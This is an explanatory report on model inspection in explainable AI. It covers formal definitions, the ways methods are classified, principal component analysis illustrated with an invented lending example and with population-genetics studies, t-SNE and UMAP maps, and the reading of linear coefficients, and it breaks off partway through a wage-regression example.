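# Model inspection in explainable AI: what a model's internals, its data and the influence of its variables can explain

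## What is model inspection, and what does it examine?

Model inspection is a family of methods in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that aims to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. An inspection method takes a trained model and produces a number, picture or text that shows some property of the model, such as how strongly its output depends on a person's income.

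### Models, variables and predictions

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to examples. A lender, for instance, might have records of past borrowers, each with facts about the person, such as income and spending, and an outcome, such as whether the person repaid. Each kind of fact is a variable (called a "feature" in much of the literature). The algorithm searches for a function that predicts the outcome from the variables with few mistakes, and the function it finds is the trained model. For a new applicant with record x, the model b returns a prediction b(x).

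Training sets a model's parameters. In a linear model with two variables, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the parameters are the two weights, which a person can read directly. In a decision tree, they are the variables it tests and the thresholds at which it branches. A neural network has far more parameters. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and no person can follow them all from input to output.

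People usually check a model by its score on records held back from training. According to *Inspection*, a chapter in the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, this score is enough only if the metric and the test data perfectly match the conditions of use, and they rarely do. A score can also miss discrimination. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. Ethnicity was not among its inputs, yet the program lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities, because surnames and places of birth carried the same information. If a school's past decisions already contain such a pattern, a model that agrees with them will score well.

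### Global and local explanations

An explanation can concern the whole model or a single prediction. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow the entire reasoning that leads to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when a person can follow only the reasons for a specific decision. For the lender, a global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, and a local explanation describes why it turned down this applicant. The two can differ sharply. For example, a column that records past bankruptcies may hardly matter on average, since nearly everyone has the same entry, and still decide the case of the few people whose entry differs.

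Full global understanding of a model is rare. Molnar would reserve the term "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as a very short tree or a regression with very few coefficients. Most global methods describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset, which can conceal groups of people whom the model treats in opposite ways. One remedy is to apply a global method to a subset of the records. Another is to look for patterns across many local explanations. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of SpRAy, which finds recurring and possibly spurious patterns in an image classifier's behaviour by clustering the heatmaps that explain its individual classifications.

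### The formal definition

Guidotti and colleagues also gave the definition of inspection that later surveys repeat. They start with a black box b, a predictor whose reasoning people cannot follow, and a dataset D = {X, Y}, where X holds the records and Y the true outcomes. They then distinguish several problems by what a person wants to get from b and D.

The model explanation problem is to find a function that takes a black box b and a dataset D and returns a second predictor, f(b, D) = c_g, which people can read and which imitates b as a whole. A typical solution is a decision tree fitted to the black box's predictions. The tree's accuracy measures how well its predictions match the true outcomes, while its fidelity measures how well they match b's predictions, whether or not those are correct. A tree that reproduces 95 of the black box's 100 predictions has a fidelity of 95%, even if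 30 of those 100 were wrong.

The outcome explanation problem is narrower. Here f(b, D) = c_l, where c_l is a readable predictor that has to explain only b's output for a particular record. The explanation might be one path through a decision tree, or one rule such as "if income is below this level and debt is above that one, reject".

The inspection problem involves no second predictor at all. Its solution is a function

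f(b, D) = v

where v is a representation of the black box's behaviour. The example that Guidotti and colleagues give is sensitivity analysis: vary the input of b, observe how the predictions change, and plot the result. Since v makes no predictions, nobody can compute a fidelity score for it, and there is no routine check on whether a plot or a ranking represents the model well. Someone who doubts an inspection result has to test it in some other way, for instance on a model whose workings are already known.

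The definition leaves two things unclear. The first is its inputs and outputs. Guidotti and colleagues describe the output as a visual representation in their formal statement, but as a visual or textual one in the sentence before it. Fouladgar and Främling (2020), in *XAI-P-T*, restate the problem as r = f(b, X), where r is a visual or textual representation "of some property of b". Their version omits the outcomes Y, which some methods need. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when someone shuffles one variable's values among the records, and that error can't be calculated without the true outcomes. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one variable takes successive values, needs only X.

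The second is where D comes from. Guidotti and colleagues note that in real life the data used to train a black box are generally unknown, although most of the methods they survey use those data. An outside inspector therefore has to supply other records, and a result averaged over those records depends partly on which people are in them.

### Where usage differs

Fouladgar and Främling place inspection "somehow in the middle" between model explanation and outcome explanation. Inspection is better treated as independent of that distinction, since a plot can show either an average over a whole dataset or the response for one applicant. Other writers narrow the term, but in opposite directions.

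In *Explaining any black box model using real data*, Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) sort explanation methods into global explanations, local explanations and model inspection, a term they reserve for "describing internal components of the model". They class partial dependence plots as global explanations rather than model inspection.

The developers of scikit-learn use "inspection" to mean nearly the opposite. Their module of "tools for model inspection" contains permutation importance, partial dependence, and displays for plotting partial dependence and decision boundaries. These all basically work by feeding records to a model and looking at its output. Principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises the data as a few weighted combinations of variables, is in a different module. The developers use the term less strictly in their documentation, though. Of the six worked examples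 on the *Inspection* module's page, one covers pitfalls in interpreting the coefficients of linear models, and another compares permutation importance with a score that random forests (large collections of decision trees) compute from their own splits.

Guidotti and colleagues describe inspection methods as tools for studying both how the black box works internally and what can happen when it receives a certain input. This broad sense is more useful because people's questions about a model can involve both its internals and its responses to inputs. Here, model inspection means producing a number, picture or text that shows some property of a trained model, using its internals, its data or its responses to inputs. This includes dividing a single prediction into a score for each variable, which Guidotti and colleagues would in many cases classify as outcome explanation.

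### What a method consults

Within so broad a field, the most practical way to sort methods is by what they have to look at.

| What the method consults | Example | Where it applies | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data alone | Principal component analysis | Any model, or none | Pre-model, model-agnostic |
| The model's answers to inputs | Permutation importance | Any model that accepts queries | Post hoc, model-agnostic |
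| The model's internals | Coefficients, tree splits, activations in a neural network | One kind of model | Model-specific |

Methods that use only the data are applied before any model exists. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* lists PCA among the "pre-model" methods, which do not depend on a particular architecture. Schwalbe and Finzel also put PCA under pre-model interpretability, where explainability meets ordinary data analysis.

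It is debatable whether a PCA of the lender's records counts as model inspection, because it fits the form f(b, D) = v only if f ignores b. The PCA is identical for a good model and a worthless one trained on the same records, so it cannot represent either one's behaviour. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) acknowledges that such methods do not explain the model itself, but they give insight into the data that shape what the model learns.

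Björklund and colleagues give a stronger reason for including them, arguing that the model cannot always be cleanly separated from the data. In their example, the data points lie along two lines, one where the variable x2 is about −1 and one where it is about +1, with nothing in between. Two models can classify every real point equally well and still classify the empty space differently. An explanation built from points scattered at random around a record, including points in the empty space, may then rank x2 as more relevant than the real data warrant. That explanation would be accurate for the model but of doubtful use to anyone who never encounters a record in that space. An inspector would have to study the data to notice the problem.

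Some inspection methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Molnar describes their common procedure as four steps: sample some records, alter them, obtain the model's predictions for the altered records, and aggregate the results. To measure the permutation importance of income, for example, the inspector shuffles the income column in a sample, collects the new predictions, and compares their error with the error before shuffling. The procedure doesn't use the model's weights or splits, so it works unchanged on a linear model or a neural network.

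A method that examines a model's internals works only on models that have the parts it examines, such as coefficients or, in neural networks, activations (the values that units take for a given input). Schwalbe and Finzel also classify methods that draw heatmaps from gradients, the rates at which a network's output changes with its inputs, as strictly model-specific. They recognise an intermediate class, citing DeepRED, which extracts rules from a network by working backwards through the outputs of its layers. It needs those outputs but not the full architecture.

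The term "model-agnostic" covers both methods that use only the data and methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Permutation importance qualifies because it works the same way on every model, while PCA qualifies because it doesn't use a model at all. Sources apply the term inconsistently. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) includes a table of data visualisation methods that classes PCA as model-agnostic and t-SNE, a non-linear technique for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, as model-specific. Neither technique involves a predictor, and the medical imaging survey treats them as two examples of the same thing. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, limits the term to tools that people apply after training, which would exclude PCA.

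These labels are useful mainly because they show what access an inspector needs. An inspector with the full model can use everything in the table, while one who can only send queries cannot see the coefficients or activations. Guidotti and colleagues mention a harder situation, in which the inspector has a fixed set of past decisions and may not query the black box. Even permutation importance is then impossible, because it requires predictions for records that never existed, so the inspector can study only the data and the decisions recorded in them.

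Partial dependence plots are also more convenient, as Molnar points out, because a lender can keep using them when it replaces one model with another. A lender that reads regression coefficients has to learn a new way of explaining if it switches to a list of rules.

### The word "intrinsic"

A second pair of labels, "intrinsic" and "post hoc", causes more trouble than the first. The *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* calls interpretability intrinsic when it comes from keeping the model simple, as with a short decision tree or a linear model with few non-zero weights, and post hoc when it comes from applying a method to the model after training. Fouladgar and Främling equate intrinsic interpretability with a fourth problem that Guidotti and colleagues define, transparent box design. This means learning from D a predictor that people can read directly, so no black box arises.

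In this sense, interpreting an intrinsically interpretable model is always model-specific, because a person reads its coefficients or splits, which belong only to that kind of model. *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models*, a review on cardiac imaging, shows that an explanation can also be model-specific without coming from a simple model. For example, finding the images to which one unit of a neural network responds most strongly is both model-specific and post hoc. People can also use post hoc methods on simple models, for example by computing permutation importance for a decision tree.

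Other authors use "intrinsic" more broadly. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), "model-intrinsic" covers any explanation algorithm that depends on the model's architecture, so it means the same as "model-specific". *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) extends intrinsic interpretability to components of models that nobody could understand as a whole, such as attention weights in a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) and the contributions of variables in a random forest.

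The word "intrinsic" can also apply to methods for studying the data. *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) calls PCA "intrinsically interpretable" because it is linear and its weights can be read directly. In a standard dataset of iris flowers, the third variable has a weight of 0.856 in the first component, far above the others. A reader who combines this claim with the rule that intrinsic interpretation is always model-specific might conclude that PCA is model-specific, which contradicts the surveys that call it model-agnostic or pre-model.

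The two statements don't contradict each other because they concern different objects. PCA is a small linear transformation, and its weights are as specific to it as coefficients are to a regression. But PCA is agnostic to the lending model that someone trains afterwards, because it never uses that model. Anyone who counts the study of the data as intrinsic has to give up the rule that intrinsic means model-specific. From here on, "intrinsic" refers only to models designed to be simple enough to read.

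Even in that sense, the category's boundaries are unclear. Molnar uses the example of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes that most textbooks call interpretable. Its raw coefficients are hard to use until someone converts them into odds ratios. Expressing a variable's effect as a change in probability takes a further calculation that works equally well on other models and so looks post hoc. Conversely, a large set of boosted trees (trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors so far) is normally unreadable. But if each tree may make only one split, the result is close to a sum of separate curves, one per variable, which a person can plot and read.

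### An example: income and spending

Because inspection has no fidelity score, this report uses the following invented example throughout, in which the right answer is known in advance.

A lender records each applicant's income, x1, and spending, x2. It standardises both variables by subtracting the average from every value and dividing by the standard deviation, so 0 is average, 1 is one standard deviation above average, and each variable has variance 1. The two variables are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, so people who earn more usually spend more. A plot of one variable against the other shows a long, narrow, elliptical cloud of points, densest in the middle.

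The outcome is y = x1 − x2, an applicant's standardised income minus their standardised spending. Someone with an income of 1.5 and spending of 1.2 has an outcome of 0.3. An outcome of 0 means that the person's income and spending are equally far above or below their averages, not that the person spends everything they earn.

The variance of the outcome follows from the usual formula for a difference of two correlated variables:

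Var(y) = Var(x1) + Var(x2) − 2·Cov(x1, x2) = 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2

The outcome's standard deviation is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. The outcome varies much less than either variable because income and spending mostly rise and fall together, so much of their variation cancels in the subtraction. Some combinations of values hardly occur. For example, an applicant with income one standard deviation above average and spending one below would have an outcome of 2, nearly four and a half standard deviations above the mean. Only about four applicants in a million have an outcome that high.

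The trained model is f = x1 − x2, with parameters of 1 for income and −1 for spending. It is identical to the rule that generates the outcome, so it makes no errors. If an inspection method gives a surprising result here, the cause must be what the method measures, not a badly fitted model or noise in the outcome.

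## What does the structure of the dataset show before any model is consulted?

A dataset limits what any model trained on it can learn, so examining the data can be useful before querying the model. The most common tool for this is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the variables with the same number of new ones, called principal components. The first component is the linear combination of the variables that captures the most variance. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. People usually keep only the first few components.

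### How PCA works

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each record and a column for each variable. The analyst centres each column by subtracting its average. If the variables have different units, the analyst usually standardises each column, as the lender in the running example has already done.

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each variable on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere:

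| | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.9 |
| Spending | 0.9 | 1 |

Now take any weighted combination w1·x1 + w2·x2. PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could raise the variance just by using bigger weights. Under that rule the variance of the combination is

w1² + w2² + 2(0.9)·w1·w2 = 1 + 1.8·w1·w2

This is largest when the two weights are equal, at 1/√2 or about 0.71 each, and the variance is then 1.9. It is smallest when they are equal in size but opposite in sign, and the variance is then 0.1. The two components are therefore

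t1 = (x1 + x2)/√2, with variance 1.9

t2 = (x1 − x2)/√2, with variance 0.1

With more variables, software does this by finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, the directions w that the matrix scales without turning, so that C·w = λ·w. Each eigenvector contains the weights of one component, and its eigenvalue λ is that component's variance. Here, multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), so the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1.

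The output has three parts. The loadings are the weights, which show what a component consists of. A score is the value of a component for one record. For example, an applicant with an income of 1.5 and spending of 1.2 scores 1.91 on t1 and 0.21 on t2. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which gives 95% for t1 and 5% for t2.

Two conventions can confuse readers of published tables. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing all its loadings leaves its variance unchanged. Some authors also multiply each weight by the square root of the eigenvalue and call the result a loading. For standardised variables, this result is the correlation between the variable and the component, so the lender's weight of 0.71 on t1 would become 0.97.

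### Variance and relevance

In the example, t1 measures an applicant's general level of money coming in and going out, and t2 measures the gap between the two. The outcome, y = x1 − x2 = √2·t2, depends only on the gap, so t2 is enough to predict it perfectly. The level is uncorrelated with the outcome and, because the data are jointly normal, independent of it. An analyst following the usual practice would keep t1 and report that it retains 95% of the variance, but with t1 alone could predict no better than by giving every applicant the average outcome.

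This can happen because PCA never uses the outcome, so nothing guarantees that the leading components carry the information about it. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) traces this concern to a 1968 paper by the statistician David Cox. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) complained of a growing misconception that components with small eigenvalues are hardly ever useful for prediction. He gave four examples, three of them already in the literature, in which they matter as much as components with large eigenvalues.

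The cheek teeth of the hyena family are a clear natural example. The animals in *Characterizing ecomorphological patterns in hyenids* range from the size of a mongoose to a giant hyena of about 110 kg, so the first component, with 96–97% of the variance, is unsurprisingly size. The next two hold only about 1.5% and 1%, but they are the informative ones about how the teeth worked. A biologist who kept only the first component would lose the information needed to study diet.

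Even so, leading components often do predict well. Suppose the true rule weights the standardised variables at random, with all directions equally likely. Each component's expected contribution to the outcome's variance is then proportional to its eigenvalue, so in the lender's data the level component would on average contribute nineteen times as much as the gap. This favours the leading components but doesn't guarantee that they will predict a particular outcome well, and lenders have an obvious reason to care about the gap. *On the explanatory power of principal components* (2014) gives only a partial answer to why predicting from leading components is reasonable, some 60 years after the practice was introduced, and leaves a more comprehensive answer as an open problem.

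Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) also raises the opposite possibility, that the information about an outcome might sit in a few of the original variables but be spread evenly over many components, so that PCA makes the analysis harder. Inspecting the eigenvalues would reveal neither problem. *A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) points out that eigenvalues cannot show whether an omitted component mattered. People usually drop components to get more stable estimates, and the variance of the estimates is usually lower than in an ordinary regression, but it can be higher when an omitted component did matter.

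### Reading a real table

The iris dataset has four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* prints the loadings of its first three components. The variables appear there only as F1 to F4, which in the dataset's standard order are the following:

| Component | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
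| First | 0.361 | −0.084 | 0.856 | 0.358 |
| Second | 0.656 | 0.730 | −0.173 | −0.075 |
| Third | −0.582 | 0.597 | 0.076 | 0.545 |

The first component is mostly petal length, which accounts for 0.856², or 73%, of the sum of squared loadings in its row (each row sums to 1). The second is roughly the overall size of the sepals. The third is a contrast, high for flowers with wide sepals and petals but short sepals. The paper names sepal width as the main influence on the third component, and it does have the largest loading. But that loading alone doesn't describe the component, because sepal length has one almost as large with the opposite sign, and petal width's is only slightly smaller.

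These loadings also depend on scaling, which the table doesn't show: the analyst centred the measurements but did not scale them. Petal length therefore dominates, because it has by far the largest variance, about 3.1 square centimetres against 0.19 for sepal width. If the analyst standardises the same measurements first, the loading of petal length in the first component falls from 0.86 to 0.58, that of petal width rises from 0.36 to 0.56, and the component's share of the variance drops from about 92% to 73%.

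The lender could cause a similar shift by changing units. Multiplying income by ten and leaving spending alone makes the first component almost pure income, with loadings of 0.996 on income and 0.09 on spending, and 99.8% of the variance. Its correlation with the outcome rises from 0 to about 0.22. The change would hardly affect a linear model, since training could divide the weight on income by ten and produce exactly the same predictions. Standardising removes the dependence on units, but it is also a choice of scale, because it gives a column of pure noise the same variance as every other column.

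### Groups, gaps and unusual records

Used globally, PCA describes the dataset as a whole. *Statistical Analysis of High-Dimensional Biomedical Data*, a guide for health researchers, recommends plotting the records by their scores on the first few components, which may reveal clusters. In the iris data, such a plot clearly separates one species from the other two.

An eigenvalue near zero also means that some combination of variables hardly varies, so at least one of those variables can be predicted closely from the others. In the lender's data, income accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variance in spending. Plots of scores can reveal gaps in coverage, such as the near absence of applicants with high incomes and low spending, but they can also hide gaps, because records that differ only in a dropped component appear at the same point.

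The local use is to check whether one record lies far from the rest. The rare applicant with income one standard deviation above average and spending one below scores exactly 0, the average, on the level component, but 1.41 on the gap component, which is about 4.5 standard deviations above average. An applicant whose income and spending are both two standard deviations above average is twice as far from the centre of the plot but much less unusual, at about two standard deviations on the level component and 0 on the gap. To judge how unusual a record is, an inspector has to divide each score by its component's standard deviation and look at the small components as well as the large ones.

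Researchers use such rules routinely. *Genome-wide association study of population-standardised cognitive performance phenotypes*, a genetic study of 2,211 people in rural South Africa, applied a cut-off of six standard deviations to the first five components and removed 35 outliers. The lender's odd applicant would have fallen within that cut-off. The choice of cut-off depends on what the analyst wants to do with the records, and removing outliers is a drawback if the model will later be used on similar people.

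### From the dataset to the model

An unusual record matters to someone inspecting a model because the model may have had to extrapolate. Suppose the lender trains a second model that also returns x1 − x2, but caps its predictions at 1.5 and −1.5. Only about eight applicants in 10,000 have outcomes beyond those limits, so a training set of a thousand records would probably contain one such person or none. The two models are almost indistinguishable on the data, but for the applicant with high income and low spending, one predicts 2 and the other 1.5. The PCA identifies this applicant as someone for whom the answer depends more on the type of model than on the records, though it doesn't reveal either prediction.

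The dataset can also show what a model could have learned from it. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* lists potential biases among the things PCA and similar techniques can uncover. For example, if one component combines place of birth with ethnicity, a model without access to ethnicity could partly infer it from place of birth, as the medical school's screening program did. Finding out whether a given model does this requires inspecting the model itself.

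PCA ignores the model, so the lender's exact model and the capped one share the same two components. These would not change if the lender predicted x1 + x2 instead, although only the level component would then carry information about the target. To connect components to a particular model, an inspector has to query it, for example by moving a record along a component and watching the prediction.

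### Who is in the sample

PCA is also sensitive to the choice of records, and much of the evidence comes from population genetics. Geneticists often plot people by the first two components of their DNA variants and treat closeness on the plot as a sign of shared ancestry. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, tested this practice on a toy dataset whose true structure is obvious. Each "individual" is a colour with three variables, its amounts of red, green and blue. Red is (1, 0, 0), Green is (0, 1, 0), Blue is (0, 0, 1) and Black is (0, 0, 0), so Black is 1 unit from each of the others.

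With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components hold 88% of the variance. The plot correctly puts Black at equal distances from the other three, but those distances shrink from 1 to 0.82. The missing part lies in the third component, which runs along total brightness and which a flat plot leaves out. Elhaik then varied the sample sizes:

| Red | Green | Blue | Black | Colour nearest to Black on the plot |
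|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 200 | Blue |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 200 | Red |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 200 | Red |
| 300 | 200 | 300 | 300 | Green |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,000 | Blue |

In every row, the colour nearest to Black is the one with the fewest samples. A rare colour adds little variance, so more of its distance from Black falls in the component that the plot omits. Elhaik produced similar effects with human data. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 Asians and 20 Oceanians, East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With other sample sizes, Europeans fell on a line between Africans and East Asians. Elhaik concluded that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation.

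McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, had already explained this effect mathematically. For two populations, the one with more samples lies closer to the centre of the plot. For nine populations on a grid that exchange migrants with their neighbours, the plot reproduces the grid when sample sizes are equal and distorts it when they are not. The GitHub user dshriner, in *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, reworked the colour example in code that separates finding uncorrelated components from dropping some of them. This distinction matters for the shrunken distances, because an analyst who keeps all three components recovers the original distances exactly. Unequal sample sizes would still rotate the components, and most readers see only two of them.

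Elhaik's demonstration therefore shows convincingly how easily an analyst can steer a plot, but it doesn't justify his call to re-evaluate so many studies. Whether a study needs re-evaluating depends on how much it inferred from positions on the plot alone. Lazaridis, Patterson and colleagues (2013) took more care in *Ancient human genomes suggest three ancestral populations for present-day Europeans*. Earlier work had found that the first two components of European DNA resemble a map of Europe. The resemblance was poor in their own samples, even after they left out people from the Near East to match the earlier studies. They attributed the difference to who was in the sample, and based their account of European ancestry on methods that do not depend on how many people come from each region.

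eLife retracted a 2024 paper in which Mohseni and Elhaik extended the criticism to physical anthropology. According to the notice, Behrens's *Retraction*, Elhaik could not verify the findings and agreed to the retraction, but Mohseni did not agree. The retraction does not affect the 2022 paper. A different study from July 2026, *Principal Components Analysis Fails to Recover Phylogenetic Structure in Hominins*, examined whether closeness on a PCA plot shows that fossil human relatives are closely related, and concluded that it does not.

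As a remedy, McVean recommended taking equal subsamples, while *The peruvian genome project* weights people in inverse proportion to the size of their group. *Pandora* (Haag, Jordan and Stamatakis, 2025) measures stability by repeating the PCA on random resamples of the DNA variants and comparing the maps on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test on 813 living people, with 13 ancient individuals placed on the map afterwards, the map as a whole scored 0.89. One ancient individual scored only 0.54, and its nearest neighbour was Israeli, Yemeni or Libyan depending on the resample. A stable map can therefore place a single individual unreliably. *Pandora* also doesn't resample the people, so a high score doesn't address Elhaik's complaint about who was chosen.

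An outside inspector who has to use substitute records faces the same problem. If those records include very few self-employed applicants, the differences between these applicants may end up in a component that nobody plots.

### Maps that bend: t-SNE and UMAP

PCA can only rotate the data and drop dimensions. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, can also bend and stretch the data to produce a flat map. t-SNE arranges the points so that similar records are likely to be neighbours. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes UMAP as first building a weighted graph that links each record to its nearest neighbours, then adjusting a low-dimensional layout until the layout's graph matches the first as closely as possible. Neither method provides loadings, so the axes of the map have no stated meaning.

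Biologists use these maps heavily to display cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that the maps are too distorted for this. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map, using a measure that is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, and a cell that scores 0.7 keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The ratio between the largest and smallest distances within groups of cells grew 4- to 200-fold. Some distortion is unavoidable, since no more than three points on a flat surface can all be equally far from one another. Chari and Pachter calculated that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

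They also built a program that forces data into any chosen shape, including an elephant. The elephant-shaped map scored as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distance. They instead measured how often a cell's neighbours on the map belong to its own type. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on every dataset, and below 62% for the elephant and a two-component PCA. Because the cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured one kind of map, they repeated the test on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

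The two teams disagree less about the measurements than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues also found that the maps keep fewer than 40% of a cell's exact neighbours, and they too advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis. The teams still disagree about whether the maps are useful for forming hypotheses. The evidence on cell types supports Lause and colleagues' view that they are, provided that people then check each hypothesis in the full data. Someone inspecting a lender's dataset could reasonably take a separate island on such a map as a reason to look for a distinct group of applicants, but the island's size and the width of the gap around it would be poor evidence of anything. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, from March 2026, lists known faults of these maps, including exaggerated differences between clusters and lost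 variation in density, and offers software that displays the distortion on the map.

t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new record, such as a new applicant's, on an existing map, so the analyst has to recompute the whole map to check it. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* describes one solution, GP-tSNE, which searches for readable formulas that take a record's variables to a position on the map. For maps that do accept new records, *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* proposes LXDR, which fits a small linear regression around one record to estimate how each variable affects the record's position. The paper tests LXDR on PCA, where the true loadings are known. On the iris data, its average error was about 0.01, against 0.81 for a version fitted to all the flowers at once. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because PCA is linear everywhere, so an ordinary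 regression on all the flowers would recover the loadings exactly. The large error probably comes from the way the global version was set up.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A few records from a dataset can also summarise it. Prototypes are records that together represent the data well, and criticisms are records that the prototypes represent badly. One method is to choose prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full dataset, then pick criticisms from where the two distributions still differ most. For the lender, the prototypes might be applicants with low, average and high values of both income and spending. A good criticism would be the applicant with high income and low spending.

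Prototypes are easier to understand than components because a loan officer can read an actual applicant's file without knowing what a loading is. But the result depends on how the analyst measures similarity and how many prototypes they ask for, and variables with large numerical ranges can dominate, as they can in PCA. A prototype is typical of the data but may have had little effect on what a model learned.

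### Training a model on the components

Many people also use PCA to replace a model's original input variables with components. Salih (2024) argues in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* that this makes the model harder to explain. If an analyst turns ten variables into five components and finds that the first matters most, the finding has no units, so nobody can use it to tell a patient how an extra kilogram affects their risk. Salih adds that translating the result back to the original variables is difficult because each variable contributes to several components.

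The second point is too strong for linear models. If the lender trains a model on the components and gets f = √2·t2, substituting t2 = (x1 − x2)/√2 gives exactly f = x1 − x2, and dividing each weight by the variable's original standard deviation restores the units. For other models, an inspector can treat the PCA and the model as a single function of the original variables, change an applicant's income, recompute the components and observe the new prediction. The objection does apply to someone who inspects only the model, without the PCA.

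Dropping components does more damage, because no later translation can undo it. If the lender keeps only the level component, a model can do no better than predict the average for everyone. An inspector would then correctly find that neither income nor spending influences the model, although together they completely determine the outcome. Salih prefers to select among the original variables, but warns that selection may discard one of a correlated pair, such as glucose and insulin, when both matter clinically. The lender would have the same problem if it discarded spending as redundant, because income alone accounts for only 5% of the variance in the outcome.

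## What can be read from the coefficients and splits of a simple model?

Coefficients and splits are parts of the trained model, unlike principal components. In a linear model, a small decision tree or an additive model, they are the whole rule that turns an applicant's record into a prediction.

### Coefficients

A linear model predicts f = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, where b is a constant. The coefficient w1 is the change in the prediction when x1 rises by one unit and the other variables stay the same. In the lender's model, f = x1 − x2, the coefficients are +1 and −1. If two applicants have the same spending but one's income is one standard deviation higher, that applicant's prediction is exactly 1 higher.

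Applicants with an income of 1 have average spending of 0.9, so their average outcome is only 0.1. Because spending rises with income, a plot of the outcome against income alone has a slope of 0.1, a tenth of the coefficient. The coefficient describes how the outcome differs between applicants who differ only in income. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* calls this conditional dependence, and calls the relationship in the plot marginal dependence.

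Coefficients also depend on units. Suppose the standard deviation is £1,000 a month for income and £500 for spending. If the lender trains the same model on amounts in pounds, the coefficients become 0.001 and −0.002, and spending looks twice as influential as income. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation gives +1 and −1 again.

For a local explanation, an inspector multiplies each coefficient by how far the applicant is above or below the average on that variable. These contributions add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. An applicant at (2, 2), with income and spending both two standard deviations above average, gets +2 from income and −2 from spending, so the prediction is 0. An applicant at (0, 0) also gets a prediction of 0, but both contributions are zero, a difference that the prediction alone doesn't show.

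### Correlated variables

Everything so far holds exactly for a given model. A different sample of applicants might have produced a different model, though, and correlation between the variables makes the coefficients less stable. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one variable's variance that the other variables account for. For the lender, R² is 0.81 and the factor is

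1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

Each estimated coefficient thus has 5.3 times the variance, and 2.3 times the standard error, that it would have if income and spending were uncorrelated.

The lender's outcomes contain no noise, so any reasonable sample gives coefficients of +1 and −1. If the outcomes included random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the lender trained on 100 records, the typical error in each coefficient would be about 0.23, compared with 0.10 if the variables were uncorrelated. The two errors would usually have opposite signs, so one sample might give 1.2 and −1.2 and the next 0.8 and −0.8. The sum of the coefficients would stay close to zero, because the effect of income and spending rising together can be estimated precisely from the records. The records contain much less information about the effect of the gap between income and spending, because the variance of the gap is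 only a nineteenth of the variance of their sum.

scikit-learn's tutorial shows how serious this can be in real data. It uses 534 people from a 1985 US survey and predicts the logarithm (base 10) of a person's hourly wage from ten variables. Four of the coefficients, before and after scaling by the standard deviation, are roughly as follows:

| Variable | Raw coefficient | Coefficient × standard deviation |
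|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | −0.05 |
| Education, in years | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Experience, in years | 0.035 | 0.43 |
| Age, in years | −0.031 | −0.36 |

Union membership has the largest raw coefficient in the model, but after scaling, its coefficient is much smaller in magnitude than the other three. The tutorial wrongly describes the education coefficient as an extra 0.055 dollars an hour per year of schooling. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so adding 0.055 to it raises the predicted wage by about 13%.

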